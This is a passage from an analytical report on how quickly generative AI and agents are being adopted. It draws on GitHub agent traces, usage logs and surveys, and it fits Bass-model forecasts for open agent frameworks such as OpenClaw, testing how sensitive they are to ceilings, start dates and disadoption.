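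New projects can raise the overall share of projects with traces of coding agents even if no old project changes. In April, 33,783 of the 127,670 older projects (26.5%) showed such traces. Adding the new sample, in which 9,190 of 12,794 projects did, raises the combined share to 30.6%. The share would rise further if old projects without agents became inactive, since counts of active projects would then exclude them.

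The Bass model assumes a fixed population that adopts gradually. A curve fitted to the combined share of older and new projects would treat the arrival of new projects as adoption by existing ones, which would probably inflate q, the imitation coefficient. It is safer to follow the older sample by itself, as Robbes and colleagues did, and treat the new projects separately.

### Open agents among the traces

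Most of the detected agents are commercial products. In the February data, Claude Code and Copilot accounted for more than half of all adoptions. The rough search of October 2025 returned about 8.6 million matches for Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor, compared with about 205,000 for the open-source agents Aider, OpenHands, Cline and OpenCode. One piece of work can produce several matches, so these totals are not the number of projects.

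The search misses some open agents' work, since OpenCode may not sign its commits and many of Aider's guidance files have an ambiguous name. But even if it missed nine-tenths of the open agents' traces, the four commercial products would still have about four times as many. The headline shares therefore cover coding agents in general, but mainly reflect commercial ones.

Traces in software projects are even less informative about OpenClaw, which many people use for errands that never involve one. The contrast between new and old projects may apply to it better than the percentages do. People setting up a new business or computer may find it easier to include an agent than people with settled routines, but no study has tested this for OpenClaw.

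Commercial agents may also make open ones easier to adopt. Between January and August 2025, 74% of the popular projects that added their first guidance file began with CLAUDE.md. Since May 2026, 17% have done so, and the rest began with AGENTS.md. An AGENTS.md file written for Codex also works with any open agent that reads it. In the multi-brand version of the Bass model, this would be one brand's users helping another brand to spread.

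### Usage logs

Companies that run commercial agents publish only selected figures from their usage logs. Johnston and colleagues found that in the 28 days to June 11, 2026, fewer than 1% of active personal accounts used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output that all personal accounts generated with ChatGPT and Codex. For business accounts, Codex's share was 63.3%. More than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how much work has moved to agents.

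Anthropic analysed a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, to study what people do with the tool. The 235,000 figure is not the total number of Claude Code users.

GitHub's platform for running coding agents on its own servers produces public logs. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset from August, includes failed sessions, which searches of finished code usually miss. It found that 2.18% of popular projects used the platform. Nearly all the sessions were Copilot's, although other companies' agents can run there too. Because the 2.18% covers only this platform, overall use of agents could be much wider.

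Logs can also show whether people who try a tool keep using it, which is hard to tell from traces in code. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers whose manager used Copilot CLI had 82% higher odds of trying it, but only 22% higher odds of continuing to use it. Influence from colleagues seems to affect mainly whether people try a tool, so a Bass model fitted to first use would overstate how many regular users that influence brings.

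Even a company's own logs can miss users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked developers' logged use of Cursor and Claude Code at one firm. Of the 113 developers with no logged use of either tool, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the firm had labelled as AI-made. Another 87 developers had submitted one before their first month of logged use. Combining the logs with the pull request labels raised the share of developers counted as adopters from 80% to 86% and moved many adoption dates earlier.

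## What surveys of people and firms show

Code traces cover public software projects, and usage logs cover one company's customers. Surveys can also reach people and firms that use no AI, so they can measure adoption as a share of a whole population. But the answers depend on how respondents understand the question. Economists have good survey data on how fast chatbots spread. The data on agents is newer and much weaker, and much of it comes from companies with services to sell.

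### Generative AI, the computer and the internet

In October 1984, interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the US government's large household survey on work, began asking employed people whether they used a computer for their job. Forty years later, for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) asked almost the same question about generative AI. They first defined it as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of it and skipped the remaining questions. A separate question covered use outside work.

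About 10,300 Americans aged 18 to 64 answered in August and November 2024. They belonged to a commercial online panel, which is not a random sample, so the economists set targets for age, education, income and other traits and weighted the answers to match the government survey. Panel members might still be keener on technology than other people, so the economists compared their result for ChatGPT with a Pew Research Center poll that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In the panel, 29% of respondents used ChatGPT. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had tried it, so the panel does not seem far off.

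Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI. The share was 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

| Technology | Starting point | Early share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, August 1981 | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years |
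| Internet | opening to commercial traffic, April 1995 | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 40% after 2 years | 62% after 3.5 years |

Generative AI therefore took about half as long as the internet to reach 60% of Americans. The early internet figures come from a different kind of source, the International Telecommunication Union, which combined data from regulators and internet providers and covered people of all ages. They closely match the government survey's figures for the years covered by both.

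The version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in *Management Science* raised the estimated share using generative AI in late 2024 from about 40% to 45%, a difference of roughly half a year's growth. It also changed the economists' conclusion about use at work, from spreading "as fast as" the personal computer to spreading faster. Later data make the revision less important. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT. By comparison, 25% of workers used a computer three years after the IBM PC.

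Since the third quarter of 2024, the overall share has risen by about 2.5 percentage points a quarter, with no sign of slowing. Quarterly gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.9 points, but with about 5,000 respondents in each wave, chance could produce much of that variation. On a Bass curve, growth is this steady near its peak, just before half of the eventual users have adopted. The share at the middle of this period was about 53% of adults, so the ceiling could be close to the whole working-age population. Seven quarters of growth are too few to rule out a lower ceiling.

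### The starting date

The comparison starts each technology at its first mass-market product. Two other defensible starting dates would make generative AI look faster by comparison. Bick and colleagues note that three popular computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year, computers took seven years instead of three to reach 25% of workers. Counting from 1993, when the Mosaic browser came out, the internet took four years instead of two to reach 20%. The economists chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT for the year of each technology's first mass-market product, and they print its answers in an appendix.

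Choosing an earlier start date for AI would instead shrink its lead. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, considers counting from GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT. Generative AI would then have reached 40% of American adults after four years. A straight line between the internet's two points in the table gives about 36% at year four, so nearly all of AI's lead over the internet would disappear.

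But GPT-3 was mainly a service for software developers, and the internet also had decades of specialist use before 1995. Counting AI from a specialist product and the internet from its opening to the public would be inconsistent. Bick and colleagues apply the same rule to all three technologies, and under that rule the lead is large. Their figures therefore measure how fast a technology spread once it was ready for the public, and leave out the years it took to get there.

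Epoch AI also compared ChatGPT with older household technologies, from electricity onwards. Extending the trend to 2022 suggests that a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% of American households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT's weekly users reached 10% of the population in just under two years and 30% about six months later. The trend excludes technologies that never reached 70% of households. It also counts a household as soon as one member uses the product, whereas the ChatGPT figures count individual users, so the comparison probably understates ChatGPT's lead.

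### The low cost of trying a chatbot

In the 2024 survey, generative AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work. About 34% of respondents used generative AI outside their jobs, while 5% of people used a computer at home in 1984. Use at work was nearly equal, at 27% for generative AI and 25% for the computer.

Cost is a likely reason. In 1984, computers were expensive, and employers usually paid for the ones in offices, but households had to buy their own. Internet users later needed a modem and a contract with a provider. ChatGPT was free and opened in a web browser, and 96.8% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access in 2022. Generative AI could spread quickly because the computer, the smartphone and the internet had already spread. Bick and colleagues point out that equal adoption rates do not imply equal benefits, since people will try something free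 even if they expect little from it.

ChatGPT users can try an agent inside it with almost no effort, so such an agent could spread much as ChatGPT did. OpenClaw takes far more effort and trust to try, so the speed at which generative AI spread is a poor guide to how fast OpenClaw will.

### Having used AI and using it every day

Several organisations polled Americans in February 2026, so comparing their results can show how much the wording matters. YouGov (2026) asked about AI in general, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers chatbots. Both polled adults of all ages, but Bick and colleagues leave out people over 64.

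| What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They have used AI | 63% | YouGov |
| They use generative AI | 58% | Bick and colleagues |
| They use chatbots | 49% | Pew Research Center |
| They use chatbots daily | 24% | Pew Research Center |
| They use AI regularly | 23% | YouGov |

The highest recent figure comes from Wham (2026), *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, an announcement by a trade association of technology companies. It reports that 75% of adults had used generative AI by late 2026 and that 30% used it daily. The association says generative AI is ahead of where the smartphone and the internet were at the same point, but it gives no starting date for the smartphone. The 75% also includes people who have used generative AI only once, while the 1984 computer question counted people who used a computer at the time. When only current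 users are counted, generative AI is still ahead of the internet, but by a smaller margin.

Polls of workers agree more closely. Bick and colleagues found that 45% used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and Wham reports that 47% used AI on the job in November. According to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), Gallup found 52% in the second quarter, with 15% using AI daily. In the Gallup poll, 47% of workers said their organisation had adopted AI, so at least 5% of workers were using it even though, as far as they knew, their employer had not adopted it.

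People doing almost the same work often differ in whether they use generative AI at all. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which they did with generative AI. They pooled four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each. More than 20% of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but the share passed 70% in only one occupation in six. It did not pass 70% for any individual task.

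The same study has some evidence that people use generative AI more broadly over time. Experienced users apply it to more tasks, and workers whose jobs include a task where it is common are more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn the tool on an obvious task and then apply it to others. If so, people would try a tool well before they use it broadly, and a high share of people who have tried it can be an early sign of broad use later.

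### Agents among the general public

All these figures measure use of generative AI or AI in general, which mostly means chatbots. Bick and colleagues told respondents that generative AI is a system that creates content in response to prompts, which describes a chatbot much better than a program that books a flight.

In a June 2026 survey of 7,675 American adults, 8% of respondents used agentic AI (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). Channel V Media, the public relations firm behind the report, describes the sample as nationally representative. Its release does not say how the survey defined an agent, so the 8% could include both OpenClaw users and people who let Google book a restaurant table. The firm also gave the share as 7% in an email to journalists. It sells help with getting brands into AI answers, so it gains if people believe that agents will soon do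 the shopping.

The 40% in the article's title is the share of respondents who would let an agent do at least one task on a list. Only 12% would let one book a restaurant, the most popular task. A longer list would probably have produced a higher total, and the release does not give the number of tasks listed.

The survey may also underestimate agent use. It found that 32% to 47% of people used generative AI, depending on the generation, while Bick and colleagues found 61.8% among adults under 65. That is about 1.4 times the survey's figure when its oldest generation is excluded. If the survey undercounts agent users to the same degree, the true share of agent users would be about 11%.

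Epoch AI (2026) runs a poll better suited to this question. It surveys Americans through the company Ipsos, using a panel recruited by sampling home addresses. The poll's list of AI services includes an invented one, and Ipsos removes anyone who claims to use it. A July 2026 poll in this series asked workers which tasks they delegate to AI rather than to people (Ipsos, 2026). This is close to a question about agents, but pasting a report into a chatbot for a summary also counts as delegating a task.

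### Firms

Official and private surveys of firms differ even more than surveys of people do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025, all about AI or language models in general.

| Survey | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | firms of all sizes, about 20,000 each time | 18% of firms use AI |
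| Bick and colleagues | workers | 41% use generative AI for their job |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | senior leaders of firms | 54% of workers are at firms that use language models, and 78% at firms that use any AI |

Most of the difference comes from whether the surveys count firms or workers. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. If all of these large firms used AI and no others did, a survey that counts firms would report 0.9% and a survey that counts workers would report 56%. Large firms do use AI more than small ones, so the 18% and 78% figures are consistent.

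Survey wording also affects the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. By that measure, adoption had risen by 68% in a year, to a little under 10% in September. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and by the end of the year the figure was 18%. In manufacturing, the reported share was 159% higher with the new question than with the old one. A chart that joined the two series would show a jump caused mostly by the change in wording.

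Consultancies ask about agents more directly. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their companies were scaling agents, up from 27%, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. In Genpact's November 2026 survey, 79% of companies had agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly.

Genpact's 79% cannot be true of American firms as a whole. The Census Bureau's figure for AI of any kind was 18% at the end of 2025, and even if it kept growing by 68% a year, it would reach only about 30% by the end of 2026. The survey must therefore cover a select group, most likely larger companies. McKinsey's figures also fit the pattern in the official data. Allen points out that a large company is more likely to answer yes because it has more departments where somebody might be using AI.

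The 79% and 20% figures come from the same survey, so the gap between them must have another cause. "In production" usually means an agent does real work outside a test, so a company with a single agent sorting invoices could count. "Broadly" is a much stricter standard. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as an agent, and companies now use that term for some software they would have called automation a few years ago.

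McKinsey and Genpact both sell services that help companies adopt AI, which may influence whom they survey and which figure they put first. They also benefit from reporting a gap between trying agents and using them broadly, because companies may pay for help closing it. Executives may exaggerate too. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, although nobody has measured how much this affects their answers.

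Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well so far. At the start of 2025, about 9% told the Census Bureau they planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June was in line with that. Before the end of 2025, more than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. A similar official question about agents would be a far better basis for a forecast than the consultancies' figures.

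### Differences between countries

Almost all the evidence above is American. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review written with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. But they report that adoption varies widely, from more than half the population in some countries to probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

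Surveys from different countries are hard to compare when their questions differ. A project in India by Garimella, at Rutgers University, uses the questions that Bick and colleagues wrote, so its results can be compared with the American ones. No comparable international survey exists for agents. American figures for chatbots or agents should not be scaled up to the world, because the ceiling on adoption and the cost of adopting both differ from country to country.

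### Whether agents are spreading faster than any earlier software

The evidence that agents are spreading faster than earlier technologies is strongest for programmers. JetBrains found that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in mid-2026, about a year and a half after these agents began to become everyday products. Traces of agents in new GitHub projects also suggest rapid adoption. None of the browsers, smartphones or open-source tools in the earlier table spread as fast after launch, except perhaps Netscape, but none of those figures is limited to one profession. Some groups, especially secretaries and other office staff, also adopted computers well before everyone else, and it still took more than twenty years for 70% of adults to use one.

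The claim does not hold among the general public, because chatbots had spread much further at the same age. Bick and colleagues ran a pilot survey in June 2024, 19 months after ChatGPT's launch, and got results similar to those from August and November, when about 40% of adults used generative AI. Agents had reached 8%, or perhaps 11% after the correction above, by June 2026, about 18 months after the start of 2025. Counting from AutoGPT in 2023 would make agents look slower still. Counting from OpenClaw's release would leave only seven months, but the 8% also includes users of commercial agents that came out earlier.

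The gap between trial and broad use weakens the claim further. In Wham's figures, 40% of people who have used generative AI use it every day. Among workers who told Gallup they use AI, 29% use it daily. In Genpact's survey, only about a quarter of companies with agents in production use them broadly. These ratios measure different things and don't prove that agents do worse than chatbots, but they show that the highest adoption figures measure initial use. The 1984 survey asked whether people used a computer for their job but not how often, so there is no way to check whether computers did better at this stage.

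Defenders of the claim can reply that agents now reach people through products they already have. Google's search began booking restaurants for American users in November 2025, and ChatGPT added restaurant booking in August 2026, two months after the survey that produced the 8%. Internet Explorer grew quickly once it came with new computers, and agents could also grow quickly inside a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. This is a good reason to expect commercial agents to spread quickly, but it applies much less to OpenClaw.

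## A forecast for open agent frameworks

OpenClaw is not distributed through a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so a forecast has to use OpenClaw's own short record or the records of earlier products. The Bass model can use either. Google's Chrome browser is a good test of forecasting from a short record, because a blogger published a Bass forecast for it within a month of its release and eighteen years have passed since.

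### The Chrome forecast of 2008

In *Gauging the potential of Chrome using the Bass model (part 2)*, Brandewinder (2008) tried to estimate Chrome's long-run share of internet traffic. The data were the daily percentage of visits to one technology blog that came from Chrome users during the browser's first two weeks, September 2 to 17, 2008. The share jumped in the first few days, collapsed, and then grew again unsteadily. When Brandewinder fitted the whole series, all adoption came through p and none through q, which describes a product that reaches its ceiling at once and then fluctuates around it.

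Brandewinder attributed the early jump to people who had tried Chrome and gone back to their old browser, as Brandewinder had done because Chrome did not yet support add-ons. The Bass model cannot represent these people because it treats adoption as permanent. Brandewinder therefore started the fit at the fifth data point, where the curve looked settled, and got a long-run share of about 9%. Brandewinder put little trust in this number because the last five readings ranged from 5% to 14% and changed direction every day.

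Chrome had 68.6% of human web traffic between July and September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), so the forecast was too low by a factor of more than seven. It was also too high for the near future. In December 2010, 27 months after Chrome's release, Weintraub's *Chrome closes in on 10% share (and new version 8 launched)* (2010) reported that its worldwide share was approaching 10% after almost doubling that year. Chrome had reached that level among a technology blog's readers in two weeks. Those readers were much quicker than most people to try a new browser, and two weeks of their visits could not show how good Chrome would become or how many phones would come with it.

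Values of p and q borrowed from other products would have given a better forecast, but only with the right ceiling. If Chrome's ceiling is its 2026 share of 68.6%, the average p and q from past products give a share of 6.9% after 27 months, and Cho's estimates for Android in developed countries give 10.7%. The actual share was just under 10%. Nobody in 2008 could have known the ceiling, and Cho's estimates did not exist yet, but the comparison suggests that the wrong ceiling added more error to the forecast than the choice of p and q would have.

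### Fitting OpenClaw's first weeks

OpenClaw's early GitHub stars could lead to the same mistake. It had 1,000 stars on January 24, 2026, 100,000 on January 30 and 196,000 on February 15. As with Chrome, a Bass curve that attributes all growth to p (q = 0) fits the data. With p at about 0.10 a day, it passes through all three counts and levels off at about 220,000 stars. But OpenClaw passed 220,000 within a month and had about 390,000 by October.

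Dropping the first days of data helped Brandewinder a little, because people who gave up Chrome disappeared from the blog's traffic and the collapse in use was visible. GitHub stars don't show when people stop using a framework. Someone who starred OpenClaw after running it for one evening in January still counts in December, so a forecaster cannot tell which days to drop.

Downloads can fall, but a forecast based on them would have been too low. OpenClaw's weekly downloads dropped to about 835,000 in May and later peaked at 4.7 million, so a curve fitted in May would have wrongly shown a product in decline.

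### A forecast by analogy

The alternative is to choose the ceiling and the starting date openly and to borrow p and q from earlier products.

The population is everyone who might regularly use any open agent framework. A reasonable guess for the ceiling is 20 million people, with outer limits of 5 million and 100 million. The lower limit is about the number of people who use one successful commercial coding agent. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a paper on what becomes of agent-written code, cites more than 5 million weekly users for Codex in June 2026 and a similar estimate for Claude Code. The upper limit is roughly the number of developers on GitHub in January 2023, though the ceiling could be higher because OpenClaw also attracts people who do not program. The starting date is November 24, 2025, when OpenClaw's creator first published it.

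The table applies three sets of borrowed rates. Its percentages are shares of the ceiling, so the choice of ceiling doesn't change the dates.

| Source of p and q | End of 2026 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past products | 4.0% | early 2028 | mid-2032 | mid-2037 |
| Android, developed countries | 4.5% | autumn 2027 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| iOS, developed countries | 2.1% | late 2028 | early 2032 | late 2035 |

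Of the three, Android is probably the closest comparison for open agent frameworks. Cho notes that Android is a free, open-source platform that any manufacturer may use, whereas the iPhone came from one company. Cho suggests that Android grew faster because a growing number of manufacturers adopted it. Anyone can also build on an open agent framework or sell services around it. But a phone costs money and lasts for years, while people can install an agent in an afternoon and delete it the next day.

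With a ceiling of 20 million, the forecasts in the first two rows are close for the end of 2026, at about 800,000 and 890,000 regular users. They reach the halfway point two and a half years apart, but no available count of OpenClaw's users is accurate enough to distinguish between them now.

The one published estimate of actual users put OpenClaw's monthly active users at just over 2 million in the spring of 2026, while both curves give a little under 300,000. That estimate was based on GitHub traffic and package downloads, so it may be too high. If it is right, either the ceiling is well above 100 million or open frameworks are spreading much faster than Android did.

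### A growth rate from GitHub projects

Coding agents supply a faster rate to borrow, and a more recent one. The method uses the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, of a share F:

ln(F / (1 − F))

If F is the share of the population that has adopted, its log-odds, ln(F/(1 − F)), rise by q every year on a logistic curve, which is a Bass curve with p = 0. Knowing F at two dates is therefore enough to calculate q, provided that everyone in the population will eventually adopt.

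Robbes and colleagues found traces of coding agents in 22.2% of their older GitHub projects on February 21, 2026, and in 26.5% by early April. The log-odds rose by 0.23 in those six weeks, from −1.25 to −1.02, or about 2 a year. Log-odds of zero correspond to a share of 50%. If that rate held, half of the older projects would show traces about half a year later, by early October 2026.

The ceiling matters less here than it did for Chrome. If only 60% of the older projects ever adopt an agent, the same two counts give a higher q, about 2.5, and the share reaches 50% in late December instead of October. If the ceiling is below 50%, the share never reaches that level.

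Nobody has published a newer count of the same projects. Other measures give growth rates of the same order:

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share | Yearly rise in log-odds | 50% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older projects with agent traces | 15.9%, end of October 2025 | 22.2%, February 2026 | 1.3 | January 2027 |
| Older projects with agent traces | 22.2%, February 2026 | 26.5%, April 2026 | 2.0 | October 2026 |
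| Pull requests that agents started | 17%, March 2026 | 40%, September 2026 | 2.4 | November 2026 |
| Pull requests with an AI co-author, 1 million important open-source projects | 2%, October 2025 | 10%, May 2026 | 2.9 | February 2027 |

The third row comes from GitHub's annual report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), and the fourth from AI World (2026). Both measure activity, so a developer who runs five agents is counted many times. GitHub counted 110 million agent-started pull requests in September, about six times the March figure. The agent shares for those two months imply that other pull requests also grew, from roughly 90 million to as many as 165 million, so agents were adding to the total as well as taking a larger share of it. The fourth row's shares are whole numbers, so its growth rate could be anywhere from about 2.4 to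 3.5 because of rounding alone.

Agent files allow a rough check of the October date. In April, Robbes and colleagues found such files openly stored in 12.3% of the older projects. The log-odds of a project having them had been rising by about 1.9 a year, which would bring the share to about 28% by mid-October. Zarzycki found instruction files in 29.1% of popular projects on October 16.

The match is less impressive than it looks. Zarzycki counted only popular projects, and the least-starred group had a share of just 23.2%. Robbes and colleagues included far less popular projects, so their older projects were probably below 23% in October. If so, the growth rate since April was nearer 1.4 a year, and the halfway date would be around the end of 2026. This correction is uncertain because the two studies look for different files, but the October forecast was probably a few months too early.

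A bigger weakness is that the rate of 2 rests on two counts only six weeks apart. With about 128,000 projects in the sample, chance has almost no effect on the rate, but the period may not have been typical. Robbes and colleagues found that adoption sped up after Claude Code's release in February 2025, again in May 2025 when several companies released agents, and again in early 2026 after a new generation of models. Their two counts fall just after the last of these jumps. The table's first row, which covers the slower months before that jump, gives a rate of only 1.3.

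Product decisions can also change adoption without any influence from other users. Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that from October 28 GitHub's enterprise customers could use every Copilot feature without buying a separate subscription. A forecast with a constant q cannot account for such a change.

The rate also mainly describes commercial agents. Khosravani and Mockus found that Claude Code wrote half of the agent-signed commits they collected between December 2025 and April 2026. They warn that differences between their successive totals do not measure the rate of adoption, because the agents had been on the market for different lengths of time.

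A q of 2 is therefore best read as a fast scenario for open frameworks. At that rate, going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes 1.1 years, half as long as Android took in developed countries. The date they reach 50% depends on where the curve starts. If 2 million people were regular users in April 2026 and the ceiling is 20 million, it would be mid-2027. But that would also mean about 6 million regular users by the end of 2026, which is hard to believe even with the users of rival frameworks included. OpenClaw's package had only 4.7 million downloads in its busiest week, and many of those were updates.

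If the true number in April was 200,000, the same growth rate gives about 740,000 users at the end of 2026, close to the two faster analogy curves. Adoption would then reach 50% in the summer of 2028, so a tenfold error in the starting number moves the halfway date by little more than a year. These calculations put the halfway point for open frameworks between mid-2028 and mid-2032. The Android analogy gives late 2029, near the middle of that range.

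### How the assumptions change the answer

The next table starts from the analogy forecast, with a ceiling of 20 million and a start in November 2025, and changes one assumption at a time. It shows the forecast number of regular users, in millions, at the end of 2028.

| Assumption | Average p and q | Android's p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Ceiling of 5 million | 0.8 | 1.5 |
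| Ceiling of 100 million | 15.8 | 30.5 |
| Start in January 2026, with the name OpenClaw | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Start in April 2023, with AutoGPT's burst of popularity | 8.2 | 16.9 |
| 20% of users give up each year | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 50% of users give up each year | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The ceiling affects the forecast far more than any other input. The predicted number of users is proportional to it, so a ceiling of 100 million gives a forecast twenty times as high as a ceiling of 5 million. No statistic published so far narrows that range much. Using Android's rates instead of the average rates only roughly doubles the forecast.

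Starting the curve at OpenClaw's first publication or at its renaming makes little difference to the forecast. Starting it at AutoGPT nearly triples the forecast, but with average rates that curve implies that open frameworks already had about 2.5 million regular users when OpenClaw appeared. That growth never happened, and almost all the frameworks available then required users to write code. Including the slow years before takeoff also makes a curve with the usual p and q overestimate adoption.

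Disadoption affects the 2028 figures less than the ceiling does, but it has the largest effect on the date when half of the ceiling is in use. The ceiling does not affect that date. With the average rates, if 20% of users give up each year, the halfway point moves from mid-2032 to about 2041. If half give up each year, the number of users levels off at 15% of the ceiling. With Android's rates, a 20% annual loss delays the halfway point by only about a year, to late 2030, because new users replace lost ones faster.

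The 20% is the estimate for American companies in the 1990s, and nobody has measured the rate for open frameworks. OpenClaw users pay no subscription for the program and sign no contract, so they can leave more easily than those companies' customers could. But users who have connected a mailbox, a calendar and several chat apps may not want to set everything up again elsewhere. Surveying the same OpenClaw users twice, six months apart, would improve the forecast more than collecting more star counts.

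### One framework and the whole category

These numbers cover all open frameworks combined. OpenClaw could fail even as the category grows, and it could lose its current lead and still succeed.

Browsers are a precedent for open agent frameworks. Netscape Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 80% to 48% in two and a half years, and Chrome, which did not yet exist, now has more than two-thirds of all traffic. A forecast based on Navigator's record would have been roughly right about browser use overall but badly wrong about Navigator.

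OpenClaw could lose share and still gain users. If open frameworks spread at Android's rates toward a ceiling of 20 million users, they would grow from 0.9 million at the end of 2026 to 6.1 million at the end of 2028. If OpenClaw's share of those users fell from 80% to 48% over the same period, it would still have about four times as many users as before.

The most widely used coding agent can change quickly. In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues found GitHub Copilot in 13,890 of their older projects, more than any other agent. By early April, Claude Code led with 16,897, about 6% ahead of Copilot. Among projects started after August 2025, Claude Code was about three times as common as Copilot, and the open-source agent OpenCode also did comparatively better than in the older group. The share of older projects using any agent rose steadily over this period.

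Adding up the users of each product overstates the size of the category, because many people use more than one. The 26,883 older projects with agent traces in February accounted for 42,060 agent adoptions. About a third of the projects used at least two agents, and 1,467 used four or more. Summing separate forecasts for each agent would have overstated the number of adopting projects by more than half. OpenClaw and its rival Hermes Agent probably also share users, since both are free and can run side by side.

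Open agent frameworks compete with commercial agents. If a chatbot that people already pay for can clear an inbox safely, fewer of them will want to install a separate program. This lowers the ceiling in the model, and it could happen after a forecaster has set that ceiling. Commercial agents could also raise the ceiling by teaching people what an agent is for, because some of those people will later want one that they control themselves.

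### Published forecasts

Most expert forecasts about AI concern its capabilities, and few give an adoption curve to compare with those above. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question covers economic deployment as well as capability, so respondents in effect expected deployment to take 69 years longer.

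That gap implies slow diffusion, but it is weak evidence about agents. The survey took place before coding agents became everyday products, and automating every job is a far higher bar than half of a population using a program. The answers are also unstable. A survey one year earlier put the two dates 13 and 48 years later than this one did, and Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. They recommend using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures instead of relying on one date, and choosing in advance which observations should prompt a rethink.

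The curves above can be checked against later user counts. If open frameworks have about 15 million regular users at the end of 2027, the fast scenario with 2 million users in April 2026 was right. If they have 2 or 3 million, one of the analogy curves was probably right. The count at the end of 2028 will show which one, because by then the average rates give 3.2 million users and Android's give 6.1 million. All of these numbers assume the 20 million ceiling, so a forecaster should test it with a survey before trusting the comparison.

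In June 2025 the research firm Gartner made a forecast closer to adoption, predicting that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Losing 40% at an even pace over two and a half years would mean losing about 20% a year, the same rate as the milder case in the table above. With Android's rates, a loss of that size delays the halfway point but doesn't prevent it, so agents could spread quickly even if Gartner's prediction comes true.

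The comparison is loose because Gartner counts company projects, while the table shows numbers of people. A company that cancels one project may start two others, which would lower its success rate but increase its use of agents. Individuals who run OpenClaw at home also don't need to show a manager that it is worth the money.

### Booms and busts

The Bass curves so far cannot fall, even with disadoption. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a model in which demand for a technology can rise, collapse and rise again. (An "AI winter" is a period when interest in AI and funding for it dry up, as in the late 1980s.) The model tracks four quantities for each technology: supply x, demand y, investment z and market capacity u, the level that demand can grow to.

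- Supply: dx/dt = bz − kx. Investment adds to supply, and existing supply wears out.
- Demand: dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy. Demand grows towards u along a logistic curve, and supply uses it up by satisfying it.
- Investment: dz/dt = αxy − cz. Sales attract investment, which fades without them.
- Market capacity: u grows at a rate set by σ when demand for related technologies exceeds y, and it never shrinks.

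The two most important parameters are α, which sets how strongly sales attract investment, and σ, which sets how strongly one technology's success enlarges the market for others. Roman and Bertolotti simulated ten technologies, each linked to five others on average. With both α and σ at 0.001, demand overshot, fell back and settled. When they raised σ alone to 0.005, demand went through irregular booms and busts, most of them larger than the one before, until it collapsed to zero. Demand cannot recover from zero in these equations because new demand is proportional to existing demand. Two runs whose starting demand differed by only 0.01 soon diverged completely, so even a perfect model would be useless for long-range forecasting in this parameter range.

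AutoGPT's rise and fall in 2023, followed by OpenClaw's in 2026, looks like the start of such a pattern, and Roman and Bertolotti argue that heavy investment makes a new AI winter more likely. But they chose their parameter values to illustrate what the model can do, did not fit them to data on AI, and do not claim that a bust is inevitable. Their closest match to real data is NFT (digital collectible) trading between 2017 and 2021, and they judged that match by eye.

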